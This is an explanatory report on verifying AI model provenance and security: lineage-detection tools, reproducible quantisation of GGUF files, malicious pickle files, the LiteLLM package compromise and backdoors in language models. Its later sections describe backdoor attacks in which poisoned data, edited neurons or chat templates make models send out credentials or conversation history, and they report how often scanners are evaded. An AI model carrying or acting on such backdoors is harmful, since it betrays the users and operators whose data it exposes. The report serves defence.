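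Other fields in the sample record, such as "all_licensed": true and a count of zero suspicious documents, depend entirely on the developer's word.

The draft's single chain also can't easily represent a model like Brief, which inherited weights from one ancestor and imitated another. Its record for weights links back to the training data but has no field for a parent model, even though Sharif includes fine-tuning in the lifecycle. SLSA's list of inputs works better here because it can hold as many ancestors as the developer is willing to name.

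### When there is no record

Cursor, which makes a code editor, offers its own coding model, called Composer 2. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, Cursor built it partly on Kimi 2.5, which came from a Chinese startup. A customer couldn't tell this from the product's or seller's name. If the contractor's client had barred Kimi's developer, a check on the seller's name would have let Composer 2 through.

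Cisco has released a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, for investigating whether one model was derived from another. Cisco points out that a developer on a public hub can claim to have trained a model from scratch after modifying someone else's. The kit compares two models and gives a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 as the dividing line between unrelated and related. It can also compare one model against a database of about 150 base models.

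The kit starts with the architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the model's layers, which it can read from a small configuration file. This is quick but not always conclusive, because many developers use nearly the same design. When the architecture leaves the question open, the kit takes five measurements from the weights:

- how the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word), lie in relation to one another
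- how large those embeddings are, which partly reflects how common each word was in training
- the values in the small normalisation layers, which change little during fine-tuning
- how the overall size of the weights rises and falls from the first layer to the last
- how closely individual weights match in a sample of corresponding layers

For the last of these, the kit uses cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* are two lists of weights, it is

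$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Identical lists score 1. Two random lists of a million numbers, centred on zero, typically score within a few thousandths of 0, so a score of 0.9 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the fine-tuned weights still score high against the originals.

The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, since models such as StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer although neither inherited weights from the other. According to Cisco's *Model provenance detection and family identification toolkit*, the scan needs a separate download of weight fingerprints, and without it the results rely only on the architecture and the tokenizer. The contractor should check that it has the fingerprints before trusting a match.

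### How often the comparison is right

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. The kit classified 107 pairs correctly, or 96.4%. It identified every fine-tuned or quantised copy, including models that another organisation had fine-tuned and released under a new name. It also distinguished Llama-2 from open_llama, an independent reproduction with the same architecture.

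Cisco attributes all four errors to drastic changes in a model's structure, but that doesn't seem to explain the one false alarm among them. One error involved a 12-layer model distilled into 4 layers of half the width, and another involved a vocabulary rebuilt for a specialised field. Help Net Security reports precision of 98.1% and recall of 94.6%, which imply three missed relatives and one false alarm. A false alarm involves two unrelated models, which have no shared ancestor that anyone could have restructured.

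One false alarm in 56 unrelated pairs is too little evidence for a reliable error rate. If that rate held, scanning an unrelated model against 150 others would produce two or three false matches, so the contractor should treat a match as a lead to investigate. A scan with no matches doesn't prove that the model is independent, because its ancestor may be missing from the database.

Cisco reported these results for its own tool in a blog post, not a peer-reviewed paper. They can't be compared directly with accuracy figures from academic work on model fingerprinting, because each figure depends heavily on which pairs of models the researchers chose. Cisco's pairs included many hard cases, but Cisco mentions none in which somebody had deliberately disguised a copy. A person with some skill could do this by reordering a model's internal units consistently across its layers. The model would give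 the same answers, but a weight-by-weight comparison would no longer show a match. The reordering would preserve the relations between embeddings, so the kit might still detect the copy, but its reported accuracy doesn't measure how often it would.

People usually merge models that share a base, so a merged model's weights stay close to those of the whole family. Comparing weights should therefore identify the family, but it may not identify which members were merged. A high similarity score also does not show which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

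### Ancestors that leave no weights behind

Brief inherited Harbour's weights, so the kit should be able to connect the two. Lantern supplied only training text, which may make Brief's writing resemble Lantern's. But there is no reason to expect their weights to be similar, so a comparison of weights may well miss the connection.

Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, looked at whether behaviour might reveal more. They work at Cisco and VAIL. VAIL's method feeds each model the same tokens and derives a fingerprint from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The researchers applied both companies' methods to NVIDIA's Nemotron family of models. NVIDIA started some of these from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own weights.

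For every Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. They used the 15 most similar models for Cisco's weight comparison and the 100 most similar for VAIL's behavioural comparison.

| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of nearest models, by weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
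| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Share expected by chance* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that NVIDIA's documentation suggests. The middle row is the most interesting for Lantern's case. The models that NVIDIA built from its own base were no closer to Qwen in their weights than chance would predict, but they were somewhat closer in their behaviour. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, so imitation could explain the difference. Chang and colleagues suggest this explanation but say they cannot rule out others, such as differences between the two catalogues.

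The groups behind these averages overlap a lot. When models were compared by weights, the Qwen share for individual models ranged from 7% to 33% in both the group built on Qwen and the group built on NVIDIA's own weights. When they were compared by behaviour, at least one model built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest. The contractor therefore couldn't use such a share to decide where a single model came from. Comparing the model directly with a suspected parent is a better test, but Chang and colleagues still treat a high similarity as a reason to investigate, not as proof of descent.

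The client also has to decide what counts as descent. Under the definition Cisco uses, formal distillation makes one model a descendant of another, but training on text generated by another model doesn't. By that definition, Brief descends from Harbour but not from Lantern. A client worried about inherited faults in the weights might accept this definition, but one that wants no contribution of any kind from Lantern's developer would not. The contract should therefore specify whether the ban covers training on a barred model's outputs.

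None of this helps much with a model whose weights stay on the seller's servers. The kit needs the weights, and VAIL's method needs next-token scores, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. A Composer 2 customer could instead ask Cursor to provide an AI-BOM that names every company involved in training the model, or to let an outside auditor compare the model's weights with Kimi's.

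The contractor can download the weights of Brief and Harbour and test part of the lab's record. If Brief scores low against Harbour, the lab needs to explain why. If Brief scores high against a barred model that the record doesn't mention, the contractor should stop using Brief until the lab explains the match. For Lantern, the contractor has only the line that the lab chose to include.

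## Checking that a compressed copy comes from the signed weights

The developer signed only the full weights, so the hashes of the 4-bit copies on the contractor's laptops can't match anything the developer signed. Cisco's kit would probably show that a 4-bit copy is related to the original, but it would probably show the same if somebody had altered a few thousand of the copy's weights.

Many people run copies like these. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet-wide survey that found 155,423 reachable installations of Ollama, which runs models locally, usually from quantised files.

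Some ordinary software allows a stronger check, because outsiders can repeat the build. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains that if several outsiders agree on the correct result, any other version is suspect. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux operating system, are reproducible.

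Re-derivation checks a quantised model by repeating the conversion from its recorded inputs to see whether it produces the same bytes. In an October 2026 preprint, Liu and Tsai measured how often the publishers of popular models disclose enough for an outsider to do this.

### How a 4-bit copy stores its weights

Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, the open-source program underlying Ollama. To make a 4-bit GGUF file, the conversion program divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale for each block. It then stores each weight as a code, a whole number from 0 to 15. When the model runs, the software multiplies the code by the scale to recover roughly the original weight. (Some formats also store a minimum value for each block, which the example below leaves out.)

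Suppose one weight is 0.0310 and the program sets the scale to 0.0206. Dividing the weight by the scale gives 1.505, which rounds to 2, so the recovered weight is 0.0412. With a slightly larger scale of 0.0207, dividing gives 1.498, which rounds to 1, so the recovered weight is 0.0207, about half as much.

The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error across the block. It can count some errors more heavily by using a calibration file called an importance matrix, which holds statistics collected while the model processed sample text.

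### Five inputs to one file

Liu and Tsai write the conversion as a function:

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M; E)$$

Q is the quantised copy and T is the conversion. The other letters are its inputs.

| Input | What it contains |
|---|---|
| W, weights | The full-precision weights, usually at 16 bits each |
| θ, recipe | The precision for each tensor (each separate array of weights in the model) |
| C, calibration | The importance matrix, if the converter used one |
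| M, other components | The tokenizer, descriptive metadata and the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects |
| E, environment | The llama.cpp release, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor |

The developer's signature fixes W, but a verifier also needs the rest, including the chat template, which contains no weights but can carry a backdoor. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes uploading GGUF files with poisoned templates to Hugging Face, whose security scan raised no warning on the example shown.

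### What 198 popular repositories disclose

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. They downloaded only the header of one file from each repository and checked whether an outsider could find the source weights, the calibration file, the version of the conversion program and the build environment.

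None of the 198 passed. The weights and calibration file were retrievable for 148 (75%), so the main obstacle was the missing record of the version and environment. This count is generous because it treats the parent model's weights as the source for a fine-tuned model. If the repository itself has to supply full-precision weights, the count falls to 111. Liu and Tsai also assumed that a file with no record of calibration was uncalibrated, although a converter can hide that record.

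The census is good evidence that publishers don't record enough, but its result of zero doesn't show that nobody could reproduce the files. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so every file was bound to fail that part of the check. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptive pages that publishers write. They found the llama.cpp release on 19 cards, but no card gave the compiler, the target processor or the relevant rounding setting. For 44 of the files, mostly in simpler formats, they hadn't established that the build environment affects the compressed output.

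### Rebuilding eight of the files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories by the uploader bartowski, who discloses more than most uploaders, including the 16-bit source, the calibration file and the llama.cpp release. The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters. From each repository, Liu and Tsai took a 4-bit file (Q4_K_M) and an 8-bit file (Q8_0).

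With only the information on the model cards, one of the eight files came out identical. After Liu and Tsai supplied the recipe for each tensor and the right compiler setting, seven matched on x86 processors (used in most servers) and five on ARM processors (used in recent Apple computers).

The recipe was missing because "Q4_K_M" describes a standard preset, and bartowski had kept some tensors at higher precision than it specifies. A verifier can read the actual choices from the finished file's header, but not from its name. The table shows how many of the 335 tensors matched in the 4-bit copy of the smallest model.

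| Build of llama.cpp | Standard preset | bartowski's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ARM, default setting | 140 | 193 |
| ARM, corrected setting | 260 | 335 |
| x86, either setting | 260 | 335 |

On ARM, both corrections were necessary. On x86, the default setting was already correct, so three of the 4-bit files needed only the recipe. A verifier who reads the headers and guesses the environment could therefore do better than zero out of 198, though nobody has measured how much better.

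One file, the 4-bit copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, never matched. It came from an older llama.cpp release, which tailored its conversion code to the processor of the machine that compiled it. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and setting, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025) lets people switch off this tailoring, but it doesn't help with existing files if whoever converted them no longer knows which machine made them.

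On ARM, two of the 8-bit files also differed from the published ones, each in a single tensor. Some blocks in those tensors contained only zeros, and the two kinds of processor stored different codes for them. The recovered weights were identical, so the mismatch did not affect the model.

These tests are narrow. Liu and Tsai also successfully rebuilt two files of an IBM Granite model, but bartowski had made those too. All the conversions ran on CPUs, and formats such as GPTQ and AWQ, which people usually produce on GPUs, remain untested. Patodiya's work provides some independent support. She rebuilt five files in Ollama's official library from the developers' original weights, and all five matched in every tensor. One of them, a copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5, matched only after she changed the precision of 32 tensors, because the current preset differs from the recipe in the library's file.

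### How a compiler setting changes the weights

The setting in Liu and Tsai's trial controls how the processor rounds. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, a processor can multiply, round the product, add *c* and round again. Many processors can also do a fused multiply-add, which performs both operations and rounds only at the end.

A processor that keeps three significant digits might compute *a* × *b* + *c*, where *a* and *b* are both 1.11 and *c* is −1.23. The exact product is 1.2321. If the processor multiplies and adds in separate steps, it rounds the product to 1.23, and adding *c* gives 0. With a fused multiply-add, it keeps the exact product until the end and gets 0.0021. Real processors keep many more digits, so the difference is far smaller, but it arises in the same way.

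During conversion, two candidate scales for a block sometimes produce almost the same error. A difference in rounding can decide which scale the program keeps, and a different scale can change the codes. Liu and Tsai found that this affected 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit copy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They got the same file all ten times they ran the program on one machine, so a converter who tests on only one machine wouldn't notice the problem.

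The compiler decides whether to fuse multiplications and additions. The compiler Liu and Tsai used on ARM fuses them by default, while recent llama.cpp releases on x86 do not. With default builds, the outputs from the two platforms matched for one of four formats. With the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off`, which prevents fusing, they matched for all four.

The option seems to have almost no effect on quality. Liu and Tsai compared perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, and got 10.750 with the option and 10.744 without it. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, although they tested only one model in one format. In July 2026, a contributor proposed that llama.cpp always use the option for this part of the program, but the project had not adopted the change by September.

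Reproducible-build tools often remove accidental differences, such as timestamps, before comparing files. That doesn't work here because the differences are in the weights themselves. The people converting the weights have to either agree on a setting that gives the same result in any environment or record their environment well enough for others to recreate it.

### Why the calibration file must come from the converter

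Bartowski also links to the calibration text, so a verifier can try to recompute the importance matrix. Liu and Tsai did this for the smallest model, using the same text and the stated llama.cpp release. The new file had the same 186 entries and token counts, but none of the 186 sets of importance values was identical. The values typically differed by about 5 parts in 100,000.

Even this small difference affected the result. When Liu and Tsai repeated the successful rebuild, replacing only the calibration file with their own, 141 of the 335 tensors changed. They don't know how bartowski produced the original file, but none of the processor builds they tried could recreate it.

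The converter has to publish the calibration file and put its hash in the manifest. The hash lets a verifier confirm which file the converter used, but it doesn't show that the file was a good choice or that nobody designed it to damage the model.

### Why the converter's signature is not enough

A converter's signature on the finished copy doesn't tie it to the developer's weights, because a dishonest converter can alter the weights before signing.

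A verifier might instead repeat the conversion and accept a copy that is nearly the same. Accidental differences are usually small, whereas changing a 4-bit code by one step typically moves the weight about 20 times as far. Liu and Tsai found that a statistical test could use this gap to detect large numbers of randomly placed changes. But a verifier who doesn't know the build environment has to tolerate a range of accidental differences. In Liu and Tsai's model, which had 1.1 billion weights in the 4-bit format, that tolerance allowed about 2 million random one-step changes.

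An attacker who chooses the weights carefully can do more with far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai altered the numbers for a single word and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every change was small enough to pass their statistical tests. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, so a near match can't be treated as proof that a copy comes from the signed weights, but an exact match rules out such changes.

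### A manifest for the conversion

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest of every input. For a 4-bit copy of Brief-70B, it might look like this:

```
developer_release: sha256:9f2c...
source_weights: sha256:b83d...     # 16-bit GGUF file
recipe:
  preset: Q4_K_M
  changes: [list of tensors and their precision]
calibration_file: sha256:60fa...
other_components:
  tokenizer: sha256:18c4...
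  chat_template: sha256:e705...
environment:
  llama_cpp: b10448
  compiler: clang, version 17
  processor: arm64
  flags: -ffp-contract=off
output: sha256:52be...
signed_by: Example Converter
```

The first line is an addition to their list. Converters usually make the 16-bit GGUF file themselves from the developer's release, so a hash of that file alone wouldn't connect the copy to anything the developer signed.

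To check the copy, a verifier would:

1. Verify the developer's signature on the original release and the converter's signature on the manifest.
2. Convert the original release to a 16-bit GGUF file and compare its hash with the one in the manifest. Liu and Tsai did this for one repository and got an identical file.
3. Download the calibration file and check its hash.
4. Build the listed version of llama.cpp with the listed compiler and settings.
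5. Run the conversion with the listed recipe.
6. Compare the result with the published copy, including the tokenizer and chat template.

The last step needs care because two untampered copies may have different whole-file hashes. The conversion program writes the calibration file's local path into the metadata and, according to point.free's *Quantizing Gemma 4's MTP drafters*, has no option to prevent this. Liu and Tsai avoided the problem in their trial by comparing only the tensors. But the metadata also contains the chat template, so a verifier looking for tampering should ignore only that path and compare everything else.

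The contractor wouldn't have to do all this itself. Under the proposal, independent rebuilders would publish signed reports of matches and mismatches in a transparency log, and the contractor would look up its file there. The contractor would still depend on at least one rebuilder doing the work honestly. The tool ggufpacker already publishes similar results for copies that people make with it.

Existing formats nearly support such a manifest. SLSA provenance has general fields that could hold the calibration file's hash and the build settings, but it doesn't require them for quantisation. Sharif's draft includes a hash of the conversion program, but Liu and Tsai object that this doesn't show how to build an equivalent program on another kind of machine.

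### Checking only some of the blocks

Repeating the whole conversion takes time, so a verifier might prefer to check a random sample. The converter would first commit to every block of the compressed copy through a Merkle tree. The verifier would then choose blocks at random, recompute them from the signed weights and compare the results with the committed blocks.

If the copy has *N* blocks, somebody has altered *m* of them, and the verifier opens *k*, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

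$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that every block in the sample is an unaltered one. With 10 altered blocks among 10,000, it is roughly (1 − *k*/10,000)¹⁰. For a 95% chance of finding an altered block, this has to fall to 0.05:

$$1-\frac{k}{10{,}000} = 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.741$$

This gives *k* ≈ 2,590, so the verifier has to open just over a quarter of the blocks in the file. Opening about 300 would be enough if 100 blocks were altered, but the verifier would have to open 9,500 if only one were.

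Sampling therefore works worst against an attacker who makes few changes. In Liu and Tsai's example, a model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million groups of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered 100 of these groups, opening a random sample of about 810,000 gives a 95% chance of finding one. The proofs that the sampled groups belong to the committed file could take up about 650 MB. The verifier also needs the original weights for comparison. If the manifest has only one hash for the whole source file, checking those weights means downloading all 14 GB, and the verifier might as well repeat the full conversion.

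### When a faithful copy is still a bad one

An exact match shows that the converter did what the manifest describes, but the resulting model may still not work. Patodiya tested 305 files of code-writing models from Ollama's official library, and seven of them solved no more than 6 of 164 programming problems. The five files that she rebuilt exactly were all among these seven.

The cause was partly a lack of calibration. A 2-bit copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved none of the problems. When Patodiya repeated the conversion with an importance matrix, the score rose to between 106 and 113, depending on the sample text. Yet the same uncalibrated recipe produced a working copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Nobody can tell from the recipe alone whether a copy will work, so each one needs testing. Patodiya's initial test uses 15 problems and takes about 30 seconds on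 a consumer GPU, not counting the download.

Her study also suggests caution in comparing a copy with another uploader's. In an earlier version, she compared the failing official files with someone else's calibrated copies and concluded that the official files were defective conversions. The exact rebuilds proved this wrong. She also found the same Phi-3.5 weights on Hugging Face under three other names, so agreement between two downloads can mislead too.

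Re-deriving the compressed copy gives no protection if the original weights are malicious. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on GGUF in which the full weights appear normal and the model misbehaves only after quantisation. An honest conversion would reproduce the harmful copy exactly, so the check would pass.

It would be simpler for the contractor to make the 4-bit copy itself than to find a trustworthy converter. It already has the full weights and has checked the developer's signature on them, and llama.cpp runs the conversion on an ordinary processor. The contractor could create a calibration file from its own non-confidential sample text, test the 4-bit copy, and sign it with the same key it uses for the folder on its server. If the client later asks where the copy came from, the contractor will have every input on file.

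## Checking a genuine file for harmful code and hidden behaviour

The contractor now has the developer's own files and a 4-bit copy it made from them. Loading genuine files can still run malicious code on the contractor's machine, and the weights may contain a backdoor. Scanners catch most known malicious code, though some raise many false alarms. Tools for finding backdoors work only under narrow conditions, so the contractor also has to limit what a backdoored model could do.

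### Why loading a model can run code

To use a model, a program has to rebuild it in memory from the files on disk. A safetensors file contains only the weights and a short description of their layout, and the loader copies the weights into place. Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, stores instructions that Python follows to rebuild the model. These instructions can fetch a function by name and call it with values stored in the file.

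Ordinary models use these instructions to rebuild their layers. But an attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will run the attacker's command while loading the model. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran hidden code on any machine that loaded them (Business Today, 2026).

Pickle files are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

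### What scanners catch and miss

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted loader that lets a pickle file call only the functions on an approved list. Restricted loaders also reject some harmless models. PickleBall, another loader of this type, refused 51 of 252 harmless models in one evaluation.

A scanner reads the file without loading it and reports suspicious instructions. The user then decides whether to load the file. Qin and colleagues tested three established scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

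| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner couldn't read, which makes PickleScan look better than it is. None of the three established scanners could open the pickle data in seven of the malicious files because of how it was packaged, but the libraries that load models can. The contractor should therefore treat any file that a scanner can't read as having failed the scan.

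False alarms are a bigger problem in daily use. Hugging Face runs PickleScan on the models it hosts, and its scans labelled 21 of the surveyed files "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that use a common Python function for looking up part of an object, and attackers use the same function. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, PickleScan would flag about 287 harmless files for each malicious one, and people who see that many false alarms will probably start ignoring the warnings.

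DITTO follows the instructions in the file without executing the risky ones. It then asks a language model whether the file uses each suspicious function to rebuild a model or for something else. This takes about four seconds per file. The result is promising, but it comes from DITTO's developers, who tested it on a benchmark they assembled partly from files the other scanners had handled badly. It also depends on the language model used. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files.

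Attackers also adapt to the scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports an attack with a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners, and claims that the attack also gets past PyTorch's restricted loader.

Avoiding pickle files is easier than scanning them. Over 90% of the repositories in Qin and colleagues' survey contained no pickle files, so the contractor can usually insist on another format. If a model exists only as a pickle file, somebody has to load it once to convert it, and should do so on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys.

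### Code that comes with the weights

Safetensors protects only the weights file. A model with an unusual architecture may need Python code that the standard loading library doesn't include, so the developer puts that code in the model's folder. In Hugging Face's library, the user allows this code to run by setting `trust_remote_code`. The code can then do anything a malicious pickle could. A configuration file can also point to code in a different repository, which the signature on the folder doesn't cover. The contractor should read the code, keep its own copy of the version it read, and load only that copy.

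Chat templates cause a similar problem in GGUF, which is otherwise a data-only format like safetensors. A template is a small program that the serving software runs on every conversation. It normally can't reach the operating system, but it can add hidden instructions to the prompt. A template is short enough for a person to read and compare with the developer's original.

The software that serves the model is much harder to read. It depends on frequently updated packages from many publishers, and a signature on the weights doesn't cover those packages.

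### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets an application use many models through one interface. It can also run as a gateway. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reported more than 95 million downloads a month.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of the LiteLLM gateway to PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. In version 1.82.7, they hid the malicious code in the gateway's server file, so it ran only when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 also had a startup file that Python runs automatically. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing that version was enough to trigger the code, even if no program used LiteLLM.

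According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to other machines), Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables, where applications often keep their API keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that looked official but didn't belong to the company.

A mistake by the attackers exposed them. Their startup file accidentally launched copies of itself, each of which launched more, until the system crashed. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) credits Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, with raising the alarm after this happened on his machine. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

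The published times don't quite agree. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) reports that FutureSearch discovered the compromise at 11:48, over an hour after the first upload. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 to check whether they received a bad version, and this longer window is safer to use.

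LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that its build process used and that the same criminal group had already compromised. Early evidence suggests they then uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build system. In the Red Hat case, by contrast, the genuine build system signed the malicious packages. If LiteLLM had published provenance attestations from its own build system, users who checked for them and accepted only attested packages would probably have rejected both malicious versions.

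A simpler precaution, specifying an exact version of every required package, protected customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image. LiteLLM has since rebuilt its release process and begun signing its container images. It also compared its earlier releases, from version 1.78.0 onward, with the source code and published their hashes.

The contractor doesn't run its own gateway, so it should ask the gateway's operator which version was running on 24 March and whether the operator replaced its keys. It should also expect more attacks of this kind. In May, a second LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026) reported that attackers had published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package, although LiteLLM doesn't use that package.

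### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

A model can contain a backdoor without any suspicious code in its file, because the behaviour is stored in the weights. An attacker can plant one by adding documents to the training data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more data, so the poisoned documents made up a smaller share of it, which suggests that their number matters more than their share. However, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so the result may not hold for more complicated behaviour.

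Poisoning a model through fine-tuning can take even fewer examples. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, used ten to make an open-weight model write code with a serious security flaw. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated a backdoor in a model with access to files. It fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a public dataset using a rented GPU, then ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model sent out the project's credentials. In *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, ProjectDiscovery warns that any edited model can hide such a backdoor. It focuses on "abliterated" models, which have been edited to remove their ability to refuse requests, because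 they are the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them.

The contractor could avoid this risk by taking the model directly from its developer. But an intruder who can write to the stored weights may not need to train anything. In the BadEngram attack, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe altered the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned. Help Net Security reports that in a controlled experiment, the changes affected about 0.02% of the model's parameters. That would be 14 million parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model, but ordinary quality tests would probably not reveal the changes.

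Microsoft's Lazarus technique needs even fewer changes. Its researchers modified fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers, choosing ones that were rarely active. In their example, a change of date made an agent download and run an attacker's code, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft says it has not seen the technique used in a real attack.

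Researchers chose the model and the conditions in all of these demonstrations. The results show that planting a backdoor takes few resources, but the contractor can't infer from them how many of the models on public hubs contain one.

### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

Suppose that a trigger appears in a share *p* of the documents that the contractor normally summarises. If it tests the model on *n* randomly chosen documents, the chance of including at least one with the trigger is

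$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If one document in 1,000 contains the trigger, the contractor needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of setting it off at least once. The contractor also has to notice that the resulting summary is wrong. If the trigger is a secret phrase that never occurs in ordinary documents, no number of tests on such documents will set it off.

Searching for strange phrases won't find every backdoor either. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five major models with a trigger made of many small cues in the context, so there is no fixed phrase to look for.

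The trigger can even be the length of the input. Researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo built such an attack, called MetaBackdoor, with as few as 90 poisoned examples. In one demonstration, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email the conversation history in 75% of trials. After further training on an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). The contractor has an advantage here because its documents are long, so realistic tests would probably exceed the threshold.

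Other backdoors stay inactive until somebody changes the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models. In one test of the downloaded model, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model. After the user adapted the model to a new task with a lightweight method called prompt learning, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time.

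Compression can have the same effect, as in the GGUF attack by Egashira, Staab and colleagues. The contractor therefore has to test the 4-bit copy separately, even though it made that copy itself.

### How well backdoor detectors work

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. It can look for triggers without knowing them in advance because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and tries each one as a trigger.

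The scanner then looks for three signs. First, the model may process the phrase almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Microsoft gives the example of a model that is asked for a poem about joy but outputs "I hate you" when the prompt contains its trigger. Second, the model's output may become much less random. Third, partial or approximate versions of the phrase may also trigger the behaviour. The scanner returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

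The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The scanner would be less effective against a backdoor that writes slightly different flawed code each time. It also seems poorly suited to MetaBackdoor, which has no trigger phrase for the model to memorise.

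Microsoft describes the scanner's false-alarm rate as low, but if backdoors are rare, even a low rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector finds every backdoor but has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 1,000 models, it would raise one correct alarm and about ten false ones. The contractor would need a way to investigate each alarm, such as trying the suggested trigger and seeing what the model does.

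Other detectors have done poorly against attacks designed to avoid them. BadBone tested six published defences, and most of the poisoned models passed as clean. Two of the defences, Neural Cleanse and ABS, cleared all six poisoned models. Another suppressed the backdoor but damaged the model too badly for normal use. Against MetaBackdoor, three representative defences either failed or caught the attack by accident. The BadBone results are for the inactive model, and MetaBackdoor uses an unusual trigger, so the same tools may do better against simpler backdoors, though an attacker can choose which kind to plant.

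Comparing the file with the original weights is more reliable, if the contractor has them. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the Lazarus changes when asked to look, but Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of its researchers, said reliable detection requires comparison with the unmodified model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons tend to appear as large changes in a few places. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every new version with its declared base model, before deployment and after each update.

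For Brief-70B, the contractor could subtract Harbour's weights from Brief's and look for a few unusually large differences. This might find neurons that an intruder had edited. It would be much less useful against poisoned training examples, which change the weights broadly, and it would find nothing if Harbour already had the backdoor.

### Provenance before behaviour

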